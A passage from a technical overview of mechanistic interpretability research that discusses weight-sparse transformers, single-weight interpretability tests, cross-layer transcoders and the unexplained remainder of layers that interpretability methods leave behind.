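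For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do the task while everything else was frozen at its average activation. These parts had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding parts of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Two units in the first MLP do most of the work:

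- one is positive if the token opens a string with either kind of mark
- the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one

Attention uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the answer. The mechanism has nine connections, and its main components have 41 connections in total to the rest of the model. Removing the part found for a task generally made the model much worse at that task.

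Gao and colleagues also tested SUBSET's on/off assumption by allowing each activation only two values. This worked for many tasks, but not all. For example, the model tracks nested lists with an activation that has three meaningful levels: outside a list, inside one list and inside two.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, went down to single weights. For each MLP weight they sampled, another language model wrote short Python conditions for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word". They tested a condition by setting the weight to zero wherever the condition was false:

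recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight active only where the condition holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

A condition passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the opposite condition recovers at most 0.25, and the condition holds for at most half of all tokens. The table gives the share of non-zero weights with a passing condition.

| Model | Passes on one new text | Passes reliably across ten new texts |
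|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model 85% of the non-zero weights have no condition that passes reliably. A condition that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models to match the best ordinary ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits the number of active units in each MLP instead of the number of non-zero weights, and reports an automated interpretability score of 0.866 for its main model.

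### The unexplained remainder

All these methods leave part of the layer unexplained, and how large that part appears depends on how it is measured. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to all later layers, are an example. When they replace every MLP and run without corrections, the resulting model predicts the same next token as the original on only about 50% of prompts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers can make the two models match exactly on a single prompt by adding a correction for the transcoder's errors. This match is weak evidence that the rules are accurate, because calculating the correction requires running the original model on that prompt. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but this figure is comparable to the 50% only if it was also measured without corrections.

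The part of a layer that the rules leave out can also contain what one wants to explain. *Darkness Visible* (2026) describes the last MLP of GPT-2 Small as a short program with 27 named units. One of its conditions is an M-of-N test that checks whether at least five of seven units agree. But the program determines only how the layer routes its input. The knowledge it routes is spread over about 3,040 other units that remain unexplained, so the program can fairly be called a rule for the layer's routing but not for its predictions.

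*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that includes a check on the remainder. It splits each weight matrix into many simple pieces that add up to the original. Each piece reads one direction and writes another, and only a few should matter for a given input. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to switch off the others, fully or partly, and the model's output should still stay the same. This test is stricter than freezing everything else at its average, because harmful effects in the remainder can't go undetected by cancelling out. So far, the method has been applied to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

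Without such a test, a claim to have found the model's rule should cover only the inputs tested. The 200 units in Llama 3.1 8B are nearly enough to choose the verb in four sentence patterns. In a more complicated sentence, the model may choose the verb using units that weren't needed for those patterns.
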